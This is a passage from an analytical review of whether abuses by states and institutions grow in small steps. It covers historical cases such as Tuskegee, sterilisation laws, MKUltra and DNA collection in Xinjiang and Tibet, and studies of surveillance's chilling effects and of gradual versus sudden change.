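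The Tuskegee study is the strongest historical case of open acceptance, at least among doctors. Ted Pestorius, a CDC official, said in 2022 that American medicine had "completely accepted" it. But the study doesn't show that small steps produced the acceptance. Its planners assumed from the start that black men would never seek treatment, and they kept that assumption even when the men came eagerly for treatment. As with British street cameras, there was no early objection for later steps to wear down. Small steps better explain why the study lasted forty years, since each extension took little extra work with the subjects already available, and nobody ever had to approve the full length at once.

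The wider public had not accepted the Tuskegee syphilis study. People in Tuskegee knew of it but thought it was a special government health programme, according to CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*. When newspapers reported the study, it caused an outcry, and Congress held hearings.

### Sterilisation and psychiatry with legal approval

American states sterilised people openly and by law. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. Courts struck down several early laws, but in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's by eight votes to one. Virginia wanted to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, claiming that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all "feeble-minded", though the daughter later made her school's honour roll.

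Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". He inferred a broad principle from an accepted law, much as Volokh describes. It is less clear that the vaccination ruling caused the sterilisation ruling, because eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, was already popular among educated Americans, and Holmes might have found another argument.

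About thirty American states eventually had compulsory sterilisation laws, under which more than 60,000 people were sterilised. Nazi defendants cited American sterilisation at Nuremberg. The practice faded over decades, without any single scandal ending it. Virginia repealed its law in 1974, but the Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision that upheld it.

Soviet psychiatrists helped the authorities send some dissidents to psychiatric hospitals instead of prison camps, particularly from the 1960s. Andrei Snezhnevsky, the country's most powerful psychiatrist, had developed a diagnosis called sluggish schizophrenia, which didn't require hallucinations or other obvious signs of psychosis. His followers could treat a stubborn wish to reform society as a symptom. Psychiatrists also gave the diagnosis to many patients who had nothing to do with politics, so its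 use against dissidents resembles function creep. Some psychiatrists may have believed the diagnosis, since risking one's career and freedom for a petition took unusual stubbornness in the Soviet Union.

In 1971 the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky sent Western psychiatrists the case files of several dissidents. The World Psychiatric Association condemned the Soviet abuse of psychiatry in 1977, and the Soviet psychiatric society resigned in 1983 to avoid likely expulsion. The abuse largely ended under Mikhail Gorbachev. When American psychiatrists examined 27 alleged victims in 1989, they found no sign of mental disorder in about half. The case is of little use for understanding how a free country loses its freedom, because the Soviet Union was a dictatorship long before Snezhnevsky's diagnosis became useful to it.

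### Secret experiments

In 1953 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began MKUltra, a secret search for drugs and techniques to control behaviour. Its officers gave LSD to people without their knowledge. Frank Olson, an army scientist, fell to his death from a New York hotel window nine days after CIA officers drugged him, and the programme continued. In 1957 the CIA's inspector general wrote that the agency had to conceal such work from the American public because knowledge of its "unethical and illicit activities" would have serious repercussions.

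That document is strong evidence that the programme went twenty years without protest because it was secret, not because Americans accepted it. The officials expected an outcry, and there was one when journalists and congressional investigators exposed the programme in the mid-1970s. By then Richard Helms, as CIA director, had ordered the destruction of most of the files.

MKUltra doesn't fit Vaughan's normalisation of deviance very well, because Frank Olson died in the programme's first year. It may still have become normal inside the CIA, which gave those responsible only mild reprimands.

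American radiation research was only partly secret. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Bill Clinton appointed, reported in 1995 that federal agencies had sponsored about 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracer that probably did no harm. But between 1945 and 1947 doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, and for nearly all of them there is no evidence of consent. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered that documents on human experiments stay secret if they might affect public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

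These scientists knew what others might think of them. Hanauske-Abel quotes an internal memorandum that described proposed experiments as having "a little of the Buchenwald touch". Its writer was comparing the work with the worst recent example he knew, so a baseline shift doesn't explain the remark.

### DNA collection in Xinjiang and Tibet

The most important current case concerns genetics. In 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that the Chinese authorities in Xinjiang, home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, were collecting DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all residents aged 12 to 65. They took some of the samples during free health checks. One part of the region had begun requiring DNA from passport applicants in 2016, so the collection did expand in steps, but within about a year and during a severe crackdown. Few residents could object, and the region's policing platform was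 already linking other records about them.

A similar programme in Tibet became public in 2022. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, estimated that police had taken samples from between a quarter and a third of the people in the Tibet Autonomous Region since 2016. Human Rights Watch found that police had taken blood even from kindergarten children.

Scientists, some of them employed by the police, published papers on the DNA of the same ethnic groups. Yves Moreau, a computational geneticist in Belgium, began to ask journals how anyone could have obtained free consent. By 2020 he had a dossier of roughly 80 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted* (2020). That year a journal withdrew one whose authors had falsely claimed an ethics committee's approval. In other papers, the methods were a warning sign. One study of Tibetans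 used blood blotted onto reference cards, a method police forces favour, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted*.

In 2021 the publisher Springer Nature retracted three papers. The chief forensic scientist at China's Ministry of Public Security had co-written two of them, and the third drew on DNA from nearly 38,000 men. The Intercept (2021) reported that eight of the 25 editorial board members at another journal, *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, resigned because the editor-in-chief had been slow to answer questions about such papers. The journal later retracted 18 of them, which California Insider's *Due to Ethics Concerns, US Journal Retracts 18 Genetics Studies* called the largest mass retraction over human rights to date.

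As at Tuskegee, anyone in the field could read the papers, but journals acted only after a persistent outsider pressed them. Some editors changed course once Moreau asked, which suggests that many had not thought about where the blood came from. But a retraction doesn't delete anyone's DNA profile from a police database, and the researchers can still use what they learned.

### Steps, knowledge, approval and endings

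| Case | Did it grow in steps? | Who knew? | Who approved? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi sterilisation | Mostly one law, in 1933 | Everyone | Government, courts, medical associations | Cut back in 1939, then defeat in war |
| Nazi killing of patients | Yes, from children to adults to camp prisoners | Officially secret, widely rumoured | Hitler, with panels of doctors | Gassing halted in 1941 amid protest; the rest by defeat in war |
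| US sterilisation | State by state, with a large step in 1927 | Everyone | Legislatures and the Supreme Court | Slow loss of support, then repeal |
| Tuskegee | Yes, from six months to forty years | Officials and medical readers, but not the men | Public Health Service | A press report |
| Soviet psychiatry | Partly, through a broad diagnosis | Insiders, and foreigners from the 1970s | Security police, courts, leading psychiatrists | Foreign pressure and political reform |
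| US radiation experiments | No, many separate projects | Varied; some published, some classified | Federal agencies and hospitals | Tighter rules by 1974; fuller exposure in the 1990s |
| MKUltra | Unclear, since most files are gone | A few CIA officials | The CIA's director | Wound down internally, then exposed |
| DNA collection in China | Yes, but quickly | Residents, and readers of journals | Government and police | Nothing so far; journals have retracted some papers |

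The American cases matter most for the claim that states can commit such abuses without a political rupture. The United States had elections, courts and a free press throughout, and its officials still let men die of a treatable disease and sterilised tens of thousands of people. But the victims had little political power. Alabama kept most black citizens from voting in 1932, and Carrie Buck was an inmate of a state institution. The cases show that a democracy can abuse some people for decades, but they are much weaker evidence that a whole population can lose its freedom in the same way, because most voters were not at risk.

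Internal review has a poor record in the table, and the 1969 panel is the worst case. This is partly a selection effect, because a committee that quietly rejected a cruel experiment in 1950 caused no scandal and gave historians little reason to write about it. Whistleblowing was also an unreliable safeguard. *Tuskegee Truth Teller*, in The American Scholar, notes that Buxtun had few counterparts and that doctors and nurses stayed silent in many later scandals.

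### From the Nuremberg Code to ethics review

Germany had rules on human experiments before the Nazis came to power. Guidelines issued in 1931 required consent and gave special protection to children. Hanauske-Abel calls the rules of that period extraordinarily advanced and says the new government stopped enforcing them.

In August 1947 the American judges at the doctors' trial included in their verdict ten principles now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first makes voluntary consent essential. Others require that an experiment could yield useful results, that its risks be proportionate, and that the subject be free to leave. The Code had no means of enforcement, and many American doctors thought it was meant for Nazis, not for people like them. In 1953 the US secretary of defense adopted its principles for some military research in a top-secret memorandum, so many of the researchers it was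 meant to bind may never have seen it.

Review by people other than the researchers came later. The World Medical Association adopted its own rules for research, the Declaration of Helsinki, in 1964. In 1966, the year of Buxtun's first letter, the Public Health Service began to require institutions that received its grants to have a committee review experiments on people in advance, but it continued its own Tuskegee study in Alabama. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, only after the press had exposed the study. The act gave review boards a legal basis across federally funded research. In 1976 President Gerald Ford banned intelligence agencies from testing drugs on people without their written consent.

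These protections have lasted for about fifty years, so a scandal can lead to lasting limits on power as well as lasting expansions of it. Unlike the Code, review boards don't rely on researchers to judge themselves, but they do rely on them to tell the truth, which the Chinese authors who invented an ethics approval did not. The boards also cover only research. Police who take blood from every household in a Tibetan village for their own database don't need a board's permission, and Moreau can challenge them through a journal only if someone writes a paper using the data.

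## Statistical studies of what surveillance does to behaviour and protest

Historical cases show what governments did with their records, but not how people would have behaved if nobody had been watching them. To estimate that, researchers look for natural experiments, in which an event or an administrative accident, rather than a researcher, exposes one group to a change but not a similar group. If the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way, a later difference between them is an estimate of the change's effect.

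### Informers in East Germany

Counties with many Stasi informers may have differed from other counties in ways that had nothing to do with the Stasi. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) addressed this problem by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. East Germany's central government made almost all decisions, and the country's 15 districts only carried them out. But each district office of the Stasi could choose its own methods, and some recruited far more informers than others. Neighbouring counties in different districts therefore lived under the same national policies but often had different numbers of informers. The borders meant little to people. Officials had drawn them in 1952 in a rather chaotic process, and Germany abolished the districts after reunification.

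In the 1980s the average East German county had 38 active informers per 10,000 people, with a range of 12 to 103. Lichter and colleagues matched these numbers to a household survey that began questioning East Germans in June 1990. They assigned each person to the county where they had lived just before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they had since moved.

People in areas with 14 more informers per 10,000 people (one standard deviation, a common measure of spread) trusted strangers less when surveyed in 2003 and 2008. The difference was a tenth of a standard deviation, which would move a person of average trust from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. They were also more willing to retaliate for unfair treatment. They earned 84 euros less a month, and between 1991 and 2010 they spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.

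People from heavily watched counties were less interested in politics, less active in it and less likely to say they would vote. Spying could have had the opposite effect, since people who hated it might have voted eagerly to keep the old rulers out. IZA's *The long shadow of Stasi spying*, a summary of the first version of the study, adds that the Stasi had not placed more informers in regions that were traditionally more liberal or productive.

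The study compares counties with more informers to counties with fewer, because no county had none, so it can't measure the Stasi's effect on East Germany as a whole. A district chief who recruited zealously may also have ordered more arrests and ruined more careers, and the estimate would include those effects. Some of the damage may also have come from learning about the surveillance afterwards. East Germans could read their Stasi files from the early 1990s, and some may have lost trust only when they found out that a friend had informed on them. Such discoveries would have been more common where there had been more informers.

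Even so, the result helps explain how surveillance could prevent resistance without making anyone like the government. Mayer's philologist didn't want to act alone, and people who suspect an informer among their colleagues are unlikely to ask who else would join them. But this distrust was not enough to save the regime in 1989. Cameras and software may damage trust less than informers did, because they don't require anyone to betray a friend.

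### Searching and reading after June 2013

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech, reading or association because they may be watched. American courts have been sceptical of it. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance, calling the plaintiffs' fears too speculative. Four months later the Snowden leaks gave researchers a way to measure such fears, because millions of people learned about the surveillance at once while the surveillance itself didn't change that month.

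*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the leaks. Some of the terms came from a list the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and independent raters scored how sensitive each term was. Searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5%. According to Priceonomics, Americans searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the government, such as "dirty bomb", but not for merely personal ones, such as "escorts". Users abroad searched less for both. The American pattern is what one would expect if people were worried about the government in particular.

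In a note published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker acknowledged that there were many reasons to expect no drop. The data came from Google Trends, which reports a term's share of all searches, and that share can fall because other searches grow. The paper is dated March 2014, so it could cover nine months at most, which is too short to tell whether people got used to being watched.

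People's own accounts suggest a larger change. In a Pew Research Center survey (2015), 17% of Americans who had heard of the programmes said they had changed how they used search engines at least somewhat. This is compatible with the 5%, because someone who switched to another search engine or avoided a single topic would count towards the 17%.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted actual visits using the page views Wikipedia publishes for each article. He added up monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 articles that matched the terrorism section of the same government list. He fitted one line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after. This method, called an interrupted time series, shows both a sudden fall and a change in the trend.

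Views fell at once by more than 30%. After that they rose about as steeply as before, from a lower level. But fighting between Israel and Hamas had distorted the figures. In July 2014 the article on Hamas had 1.2 million views, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. When Penney left that article out, the immediate fall was just under 25%, and views that had been rising by about 41,000 a month began to fall by about 26,000 a month. He thought this might be a long-term or even permanent chilling effect.

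Leaving the article out was reasonable, since a huge spike one month before the end of the data would tilt any trend line upwards. Still, the finding of a continuing decline depends on that choice and on only 15 months of data. The decline can't have been literally permanent, because at that rate the articles would have had no readers left after about seven years.

A bigger difficulty is that traffic to the whole of English Wikipedia also dropped in June 2013. Penney compared several groups of articles:

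| Articles | Change in views, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| Terrorism, without Hamas (47) | −24% |
| The most sensitive of these (30) | −26% |
| Domestic security agencies | −19% |
| Infrastructure | −2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% |

After subtracting the general dip, Penney attributes a fall of 10 or 11 percentage points to the leaks. Views of the articles on security agencies cast doubt on this estimate, because they fell almost as much as views of the ones on terrorism. Penney points out that the fall for the security agency articles was not statistically significant, but the useful test is whether the two falls differ significantly from each other. The gap between them does widen when he corrects for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, to a fall of 25% for the terrorism articles and 7% for the security agency articles.

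The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have led people to read articles about terrorism, so part of the June fall could be their interest returning to normal. Most people also did not expect to avoid these topics. Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid them if they knew the government was monitoring people online, and their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). A cautious minority could still have caused a fall of ten points. On balance, the two studies make a real chilling effect likely, but its size is uncertain.

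### Whether the drop fades

Some scholars had predicted that any chilling effect would be brief, because people online adapt quickly to new norms. If readers had been getting used to surveillance, they would have gone back to reading what they had read before, and views after the initial fall would have climbed faster than they had before June. This did not happen in either version of Penney's results, so for more than a year there was no sign that readers had stopped minding. But newspapers kept publishing Snowden's documents during that time, and data from a longer period without such reminders might look different.

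A recovery would have been hard to interpret, because readers might simply have noticed that nobody was arrested for looking up dirty bombs. The lack of a recovery is also ambiguous. Someone who began avoiding these articles out of fear in June 2013 may have still been avoiding them out of habit a year later, in which case self-censorship would have become normal for that person, whatever they thought of the NSA.

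### Unrest and face recognition in China

The effect of surveillance on protest is harder to measure because police buy more equipment where they expect trouble. A city with a lot of face recognition might therefore have many protests even if the technology reduces them.

For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected records of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched nearly three million government purchasing records for police contracts with firms that make face recognition software. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

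They first asked whether unrest led to purchases. When a prefecture, the level of government below a province, had about 18 more incidents in one quarter, its police signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, jumped just after it and then fell back. The police therefore seem to have been reacting to unrest more than preparing for it.

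Rapid economic growth or some other factor might still have caused both the unrest and the spending, so Beraja and colleagues used weather data to address this. If people are protesting across China and a thunderstorm keeps people at home in one prefecture but not in the next, it is partly luck which of the two has a protest, and the storm gives the police no separate reason to buy face recognition. A statistical procedure selected the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, and one of the strongest was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. When the researchers used only the unrest that these conditions predicted, the estimated effect on purchases was nearly twice as large.

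Weather that makes unrest more likely had less effect in prefectures whose police had already bought more face recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in these contracts weakened the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. This does not mean that the contracts prevented a quarter of all protests. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to about half.

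Where police had bought both face recognition and high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by half or more. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The result for cameras alone fits Ball's argument that recordings nobody analyses do little to control people. It also means that the later step in Volokh's example, adding face recognition to cameras already on the street, could matter much more than the first.

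In the year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks. This is a small example of automation replacing people who could refuse orders. Within two years of a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a supplier had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 49%, some of them for commercial customers. These suppliers also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Protests in one city can therefore help to pay for technology that makes surveillance cheaper elsewhere.

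The weakest part of the study is its count of unrest. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. China's press censorship could distort the count, but Beraja and colleagues answer that censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest and that counts from Radio Free Asia look similar. If face recognition helps the police break up a gathering before a reporter hears of it, the gathering will still be missing from the data. The researchers also left out contracts signed by provinces, which account for almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so they may have missed much of the harshest surveillance. They don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

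The timing of the purchases bears on the claim that harms arrive in steps. The steps were small and local, but they followed unrest, as in Higgs's ratchet. The study doesn't record whether the police stopped using any of the equipment after the unrest ended.

### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

Xu (2020), in *Authoritarian Control in the Age of Digital Surveillance*, argues that dictators who can't tell determined opponents from mildly dissatisfied people have to keep both quiet with pensions, clinics and schools. Surveillance lets them identify and arrest the determined opponents, which is cheaper, so they have less reason to be generous to everyone else.

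Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a Chinese police project that began in 1998. It linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a watchlist bought a ticket to Beijing to present a petition, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 did so later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, a method known as difference-in-differences.

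Counties in the early group increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 4% to 12% more than the others did. By one estimate, each spent about 29 million yuan a year more on security than it otherwise would have, and about 31 million less on welfare. Welfare spending still grew, but more slowly.

The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, in waves completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Using a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, Xu found that the cameras led to about 0.1 more detentions per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13. Across all the pilot counties, that comes to about 60 more detentions a year. The result held when he left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing.

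By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more people than the others. Xu suggests that the police had already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. The other counties may also have installed similar cameras by then, since the pilots were meant as a demonstration for them. Anyone who looked only at the 2017 figures would conclude that the cameras had no effect on arrests.

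Xu's measures are indirect. Spending on local police also covers ordinary crime, the list of detentions is incomplete, and the spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase. The evidence on public services is mixed. Pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected but no fewer school pupils. Xu also treats lower harvests, including 12% less cotton, as a sign of weaker support for farmers, but the pilot counties may instead have been urbanising faster. The findings on security spending and arrests are more convincing than those on welfare.

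Xu also describes a case from Venezuela, which held elections. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had used a democratic procedure to try to remove him from office, and spread them through the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. Economists later found that the earnings of people identified as his opponents fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The punishment was mild enough that many of them could not have proved it had happened.

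### Whether quiet means approval

Xu argues that governments have reason to make repression less visible, because people who see it hide their real opinions or resist. If so, effective surveillance can make people look content. They read less about terrorism, fewer incidents reach the news, and the police seldom need to charge a crowd. The data would look much the same if people hated the surveillance but found protest too dangerous.

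Page views, contracts and arrests don't show what people think. The Stasi study did use a survey, but it measured how far people trusted strangers, not whether they had accepted the Stasi. Studying opinions requires a different kind of research. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025), for example, used two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China to examine how people react to surveillance when they know the state intends to control them.

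People who fear surveillance and people who approve of it should react differently when they learn that a system is weaker than they had thought. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, accepts that digital surveillance can chill speech and expose opponents, but doubts that it can predict and prevent large-scale unrest. It calls on democratic movements to challenge the "panopticon bluff", the impression that the state sees everything. Exposing the bluff may lead people to protest if believing it had kept them quiet, but would give those who have come to think of surveillance as normal no such reason to change their behaviour.

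## Controlled experiments on gradual and sudden change

Researchers can test the effect of small steps directly by randomly assigning people to meet a change either gradually or all at once. If both groups end up facing the same thing and more people in the gradual group go along with it, the steps made the difference. Several teams have used this method to test whether people accept in steps what they would refuse at once. The most famous experiment found a clear effect, but that result has not held up.

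### The penny jars

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked 76 people, mostly students, to act as auditors. In each of 16 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a jar of pennies with an estimate of how much money was in it, and had to approve or reject it. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

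The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and jumped to $14 in the eleventh. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in the eleventh. Both groups then judged the same six inflated estimates. The gradual group approved 52% of them, and the abrupt group approved 24%.

Participants had a financial reason to approve estimates, as auditors do when they depend on a client's fees. They earned 4% of any estimate they approved, but a computer checked one round in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was more than 10% out. Approving a $14 estimate that was this far out earned 56 cents and brought an average fine of 50 cents, so a dishonest auditor would roughly break even.

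Gino and Bazerman thought part of the effect was a baseline shift, in which each estimate looked reasonable next to the one before. In a second experiment, 74 people judged twelve estimates and then valued the last four jars themselves, earning money only if they came within 10% of the truth. The gradual group's valuations averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's averaged $10.23. If these figures are sound, the gradually rising estimates shifted people's perception of the jars' value by about one dollar, not four, so many of those who approved the $14 estimate must have suspected it was too high.

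The design also had a flaw. Before the jump, the abrupt group saw ten accurate estimates, which gave them a good idea of what $10 in pennies looks like. The gradual group saw only three estimates that were within 10% of the truth. The gradual group may have approved more of the inflated estimates because they knew less about the jar, regardless of any effect the slow change had on their standards.

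These results are now weak evidence. Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the experiments, which did not confirm the original result. He said he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. His statement appeared on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he had never had the raw data himself. Investigators at Harvard, where Gino taught, had concluded in 2023 that Gino committed research misconduct in four other papers, which Gino denies.

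Bodenschatz and Walkowitz (2024) also looked for a slippery slope effect, with 681 participants, about nine times as many as in the first penny-jar experiment, and found no general one. This makes it less likely that the failed replication was just bad luck.

### Sliding or leaping into wrongdoing

Other experiments concern people's own misconduct. These are more relevant to the behaviour of officials than to that of the public, since officials decide whether to search a database for a friend or keep an unethical study going for another year.

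In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Köbis and colleagues had people play the head of a construction company bidding against a rival for a $120,000 contract. If the bids were equal, the companies split the contract. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, 86 students played the first version. Some could bribe the official in charge with a private holiday, which gave them an advantage in every later round. Others could first invite the official to a banquet, which gave them an advantage some of the time, and then add the holiday. Both routes cost the same in total.

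Players were much more likely to pay for the holiday when they could do it in one go. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern in all four experiments, including two played for real money. In each experiment, players rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery, so they had not persuaded themselves that it was harmless.

*Leaping into Corruption*, a Scientific American article that two of the researchers co-wrote, suggests that people find it easier to excuse one bad act as an exception than to excuse a series. A simpler possible explanation is that players on the gradual route had to agree twice. Suppose 60% of players would agree to pay any given bribe, and each decision is independent. Then 60% would pay for the holiday if it were the only bribe, but only 36% would if they first had to agree to pay for the banquet. Gradual political change can also give people extra chances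 to refuse. In the 1980s, Sweden's parliamentary committees twice declined to extend the country's terrorism powers.

*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh et al., 2015) found the opposite in four experiments. *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) describes one of these and reanalyses its data. In that experiment, 92 participants did 50 rounds of a task in which dots flashed on a screen and they reported which side had more. One side paid better regardless of which had more dots, so participants could earn more by lying. For one group, opportunities to cheat became gradually more frequent. For the other, they came suddenly in the last five rounds. By the end, 26.1% of the gradual group (12 people) were choosing the better-paid side every time, compared with 6.5% of the abrupt group (3 people).

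Welsh and colleagues attribute this to moral disengagement, which means finding excuses to break one's own rules without feeling guilty. Just before the last five rounds, they asked participants whether they agreed with several excuses, such as that nobody should be held responsible for a wrong answer when the dots vanish so quickly. People in the gradual group agreed more, and people who agreed more were more likely to cheat constantly. However, Reeck and Ariely note that, by their definition, all 15 constant cheaters had started cheating before they answered these questions. The excuses may therefore have come after the cheating.

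The results on bribery and dots could both be right. Players in the bribery game made one or two obvious decisions. The gradual group in the dots task made many small, ambiguous choices, none of which felt like the moment they became cheats, and they also got more practice at cheating. Small steps may work on officials mainly when each one is too minor to make them stop and think, which is close to what Vaughan meant by the normalisation of deviance.

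If so, a simple reminder should help, and one of Reeck and Ariely's experiments suggests that it does. They showed some participants a count of how often they had chosen each side and showed others only their earnings. Of those who saw only their earnings, 45% ended up cheating constantly, compared with 10% of those who saw the count. The constant cheaters also rated their own behaviour as less ethical than other participants did, so they had kept their standards but ignored them. An agency that showed each member of staff how often they had searched a database might get a similar benefit, although police work is very different from a laboratory game for small sums.

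### Six steps by a governor

The best experiment on how the public reacts to a sequence of abuses concerns democratic backsliding, the stepwise weakening of democratic institutions by an elected government. For *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) recruited 4,234 American adults in January 2024. Each read about an imaginary governor of their own state who shared their party and their views on education finance, taxation, immigration and marijuana. For independents, the governor's party was chosen at random. Yeung matched governors to participants to make the test hard, because many earlier experiments had found that voters forgive a lot in a politician on their side.

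The governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, Yeung asked participants whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election, which nineteen American states allow before an official's term ends. He had ranked the actions by asking a separate sample of 1,568 people how harmful each would be to democracy. Three groups of participants saw the same six actions in different orders.

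| Action, from most to least harmful | Worst first | Mildest first | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission | 1st | 6th | 5th |
| Redrawing districts to win the governor's party extra seats | 2nd | 5th | 3rd |
| Ruling by executive order when the other party blocks a bill | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
| Banning rallies by the other party's extremists in the state capital | 4th | 3rd | 2nd |
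| Supervising police investigations of politicians | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Stopping election offices from taking money from neutral charities | 6th | 1st | 6th |

A fourth group read about a governor who caused controversy without attacking democracy, for example by vetoing a bill or delaying the state budget.

Participants turned against the governor soonest when the worst action came first. In any given period, those who had not yet voted for recall were 32% more likely to do so if they had seen the worst action first than if they had seen the mildest first. After one action, 52% of the worst-first group had voted for recall, compared with 30% of the mildest-first group. After two, the figures were 68% and 46%.

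This partly supports the gradualist thesis, since a governor who began mildly kept more supporters for longer. But Yeung had also predicted, in a plan he filed before the experiment, that escalating steadily would protect a governor better than a mixed order would, and the results did not support this. People in the mildest-first group were only 4.4% less likely to vote for recall in any period than those in the mixed group, a difference that could easily be chance. Steady escalation therefore seems to give no added protection, although the mixed order was a fairly similar strategy because it also kept the worst action until near the end.

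The order of the governor's actions made no difference to how many people stayed loyal throughout. In all three groups, 18% to 19% never voted for recall. If people had been getting used to the governor's behaviour, some of those who saw the attack on the election commission last should have tolerated it, and the mildest-first group should have ended with more loyal supporters. Escalating gradually therefore delayed votes for recall without winning more acceptance. In the experiment, recall elections stayed available and fair until the end, but delay may be all that is needed by a real governor, who could use a year of patience to make the next election harder to lose.

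Yeung suggests two reasons why starting with the worst action backfired. People may judge everything a politician does in light of the first thing they learn. Or they may add up the harm and turn against the governor when the total passes some limit, which happens sooner if the largest item comes first. In the resistance model described earlier, gradual introduction fails only if people add up the harm.

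Participants voted for recall more readily than real voters do. In the fourth group, 60% voted at least once to remove a governor of their own party who had done nothing undemocratic, yet Americans have recalled only two governors in their history. Voting in a survey has no real consequences, so the levels of support for recall are hard to believe. The same problem affects all the groups, so comparisons between them are more reliable.

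The experiment also made it easier than it is in life to keep track of how far things had gone, because participants read about events spanning fifteen months in one sitting, with no other news in between and no governor on television explaining why each action was necessary. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated even the mildest action at 50 for harm, and the worst at 68, so Yeung's results don't show what happens when the first step is something hardly anyone minds, such as a camera on a main road. No group saw all six actions as a single package, so the experiment compared different sequences of steps with each other rather than with a single sudden change.

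### Beginning with the most intrusive question

A severe start hurt the governor in Yeung's experiment, but it can help someone who is asking for personal information. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2012) varied the order of sensitive questions in a survey. People revealed more about themselves when the questions became less intrusive as the survey went on than when they became more intrusive.

People seem to have judged each question against the ones before it, so a moderately personal question looked harmless after a very personal one and alarming after a bland one. This baseline effect favours the sudden demand over the gradual one, whereas the boiling frog theory predicts that people would disclose more after a mild start.

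Yeung discusses a political theory with the same logic, by Edoardo Grillo and Carlo Prato. They argue that a leader who attacks democratic norms lowers people's expectations and can then win support by behaving less badly than people had feared. Yeung points out that the leader has to stay in office after the first attack. Survey respondents could skip a question, but they couldn't remove the person asking, who went on to the next one. Yeung's participants could vote the governor out at once, and half of the worst-first group did. Starting with an extreme demand may therefore suit a government that people can't remove quickly. Such a government could propose to record everyone's calls, give way after protests, and settle for recording whom people called.

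### How people judge slow trends

People may also underestimate a slow change even when they can see all of it. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, in experiments with 799 people. In the main experiment, described in *Informing the Boiling Frog*, each participant saw a chart of a fictional town's winters that showed either the temperature each year or only whether the lake had frozen. The researchers made the trend over time equally strong in both.

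People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more than the temperature group did. The effect size was 0.40, meaning someone in the middle of the lake group gave a higher rating than about 66% of the temperature group. The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, though only the temperature group had seen temperatures. Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested a reason. Although the data had changed gradually, people who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to think there had been a sudden shift, and they agreed more about when it had happened.

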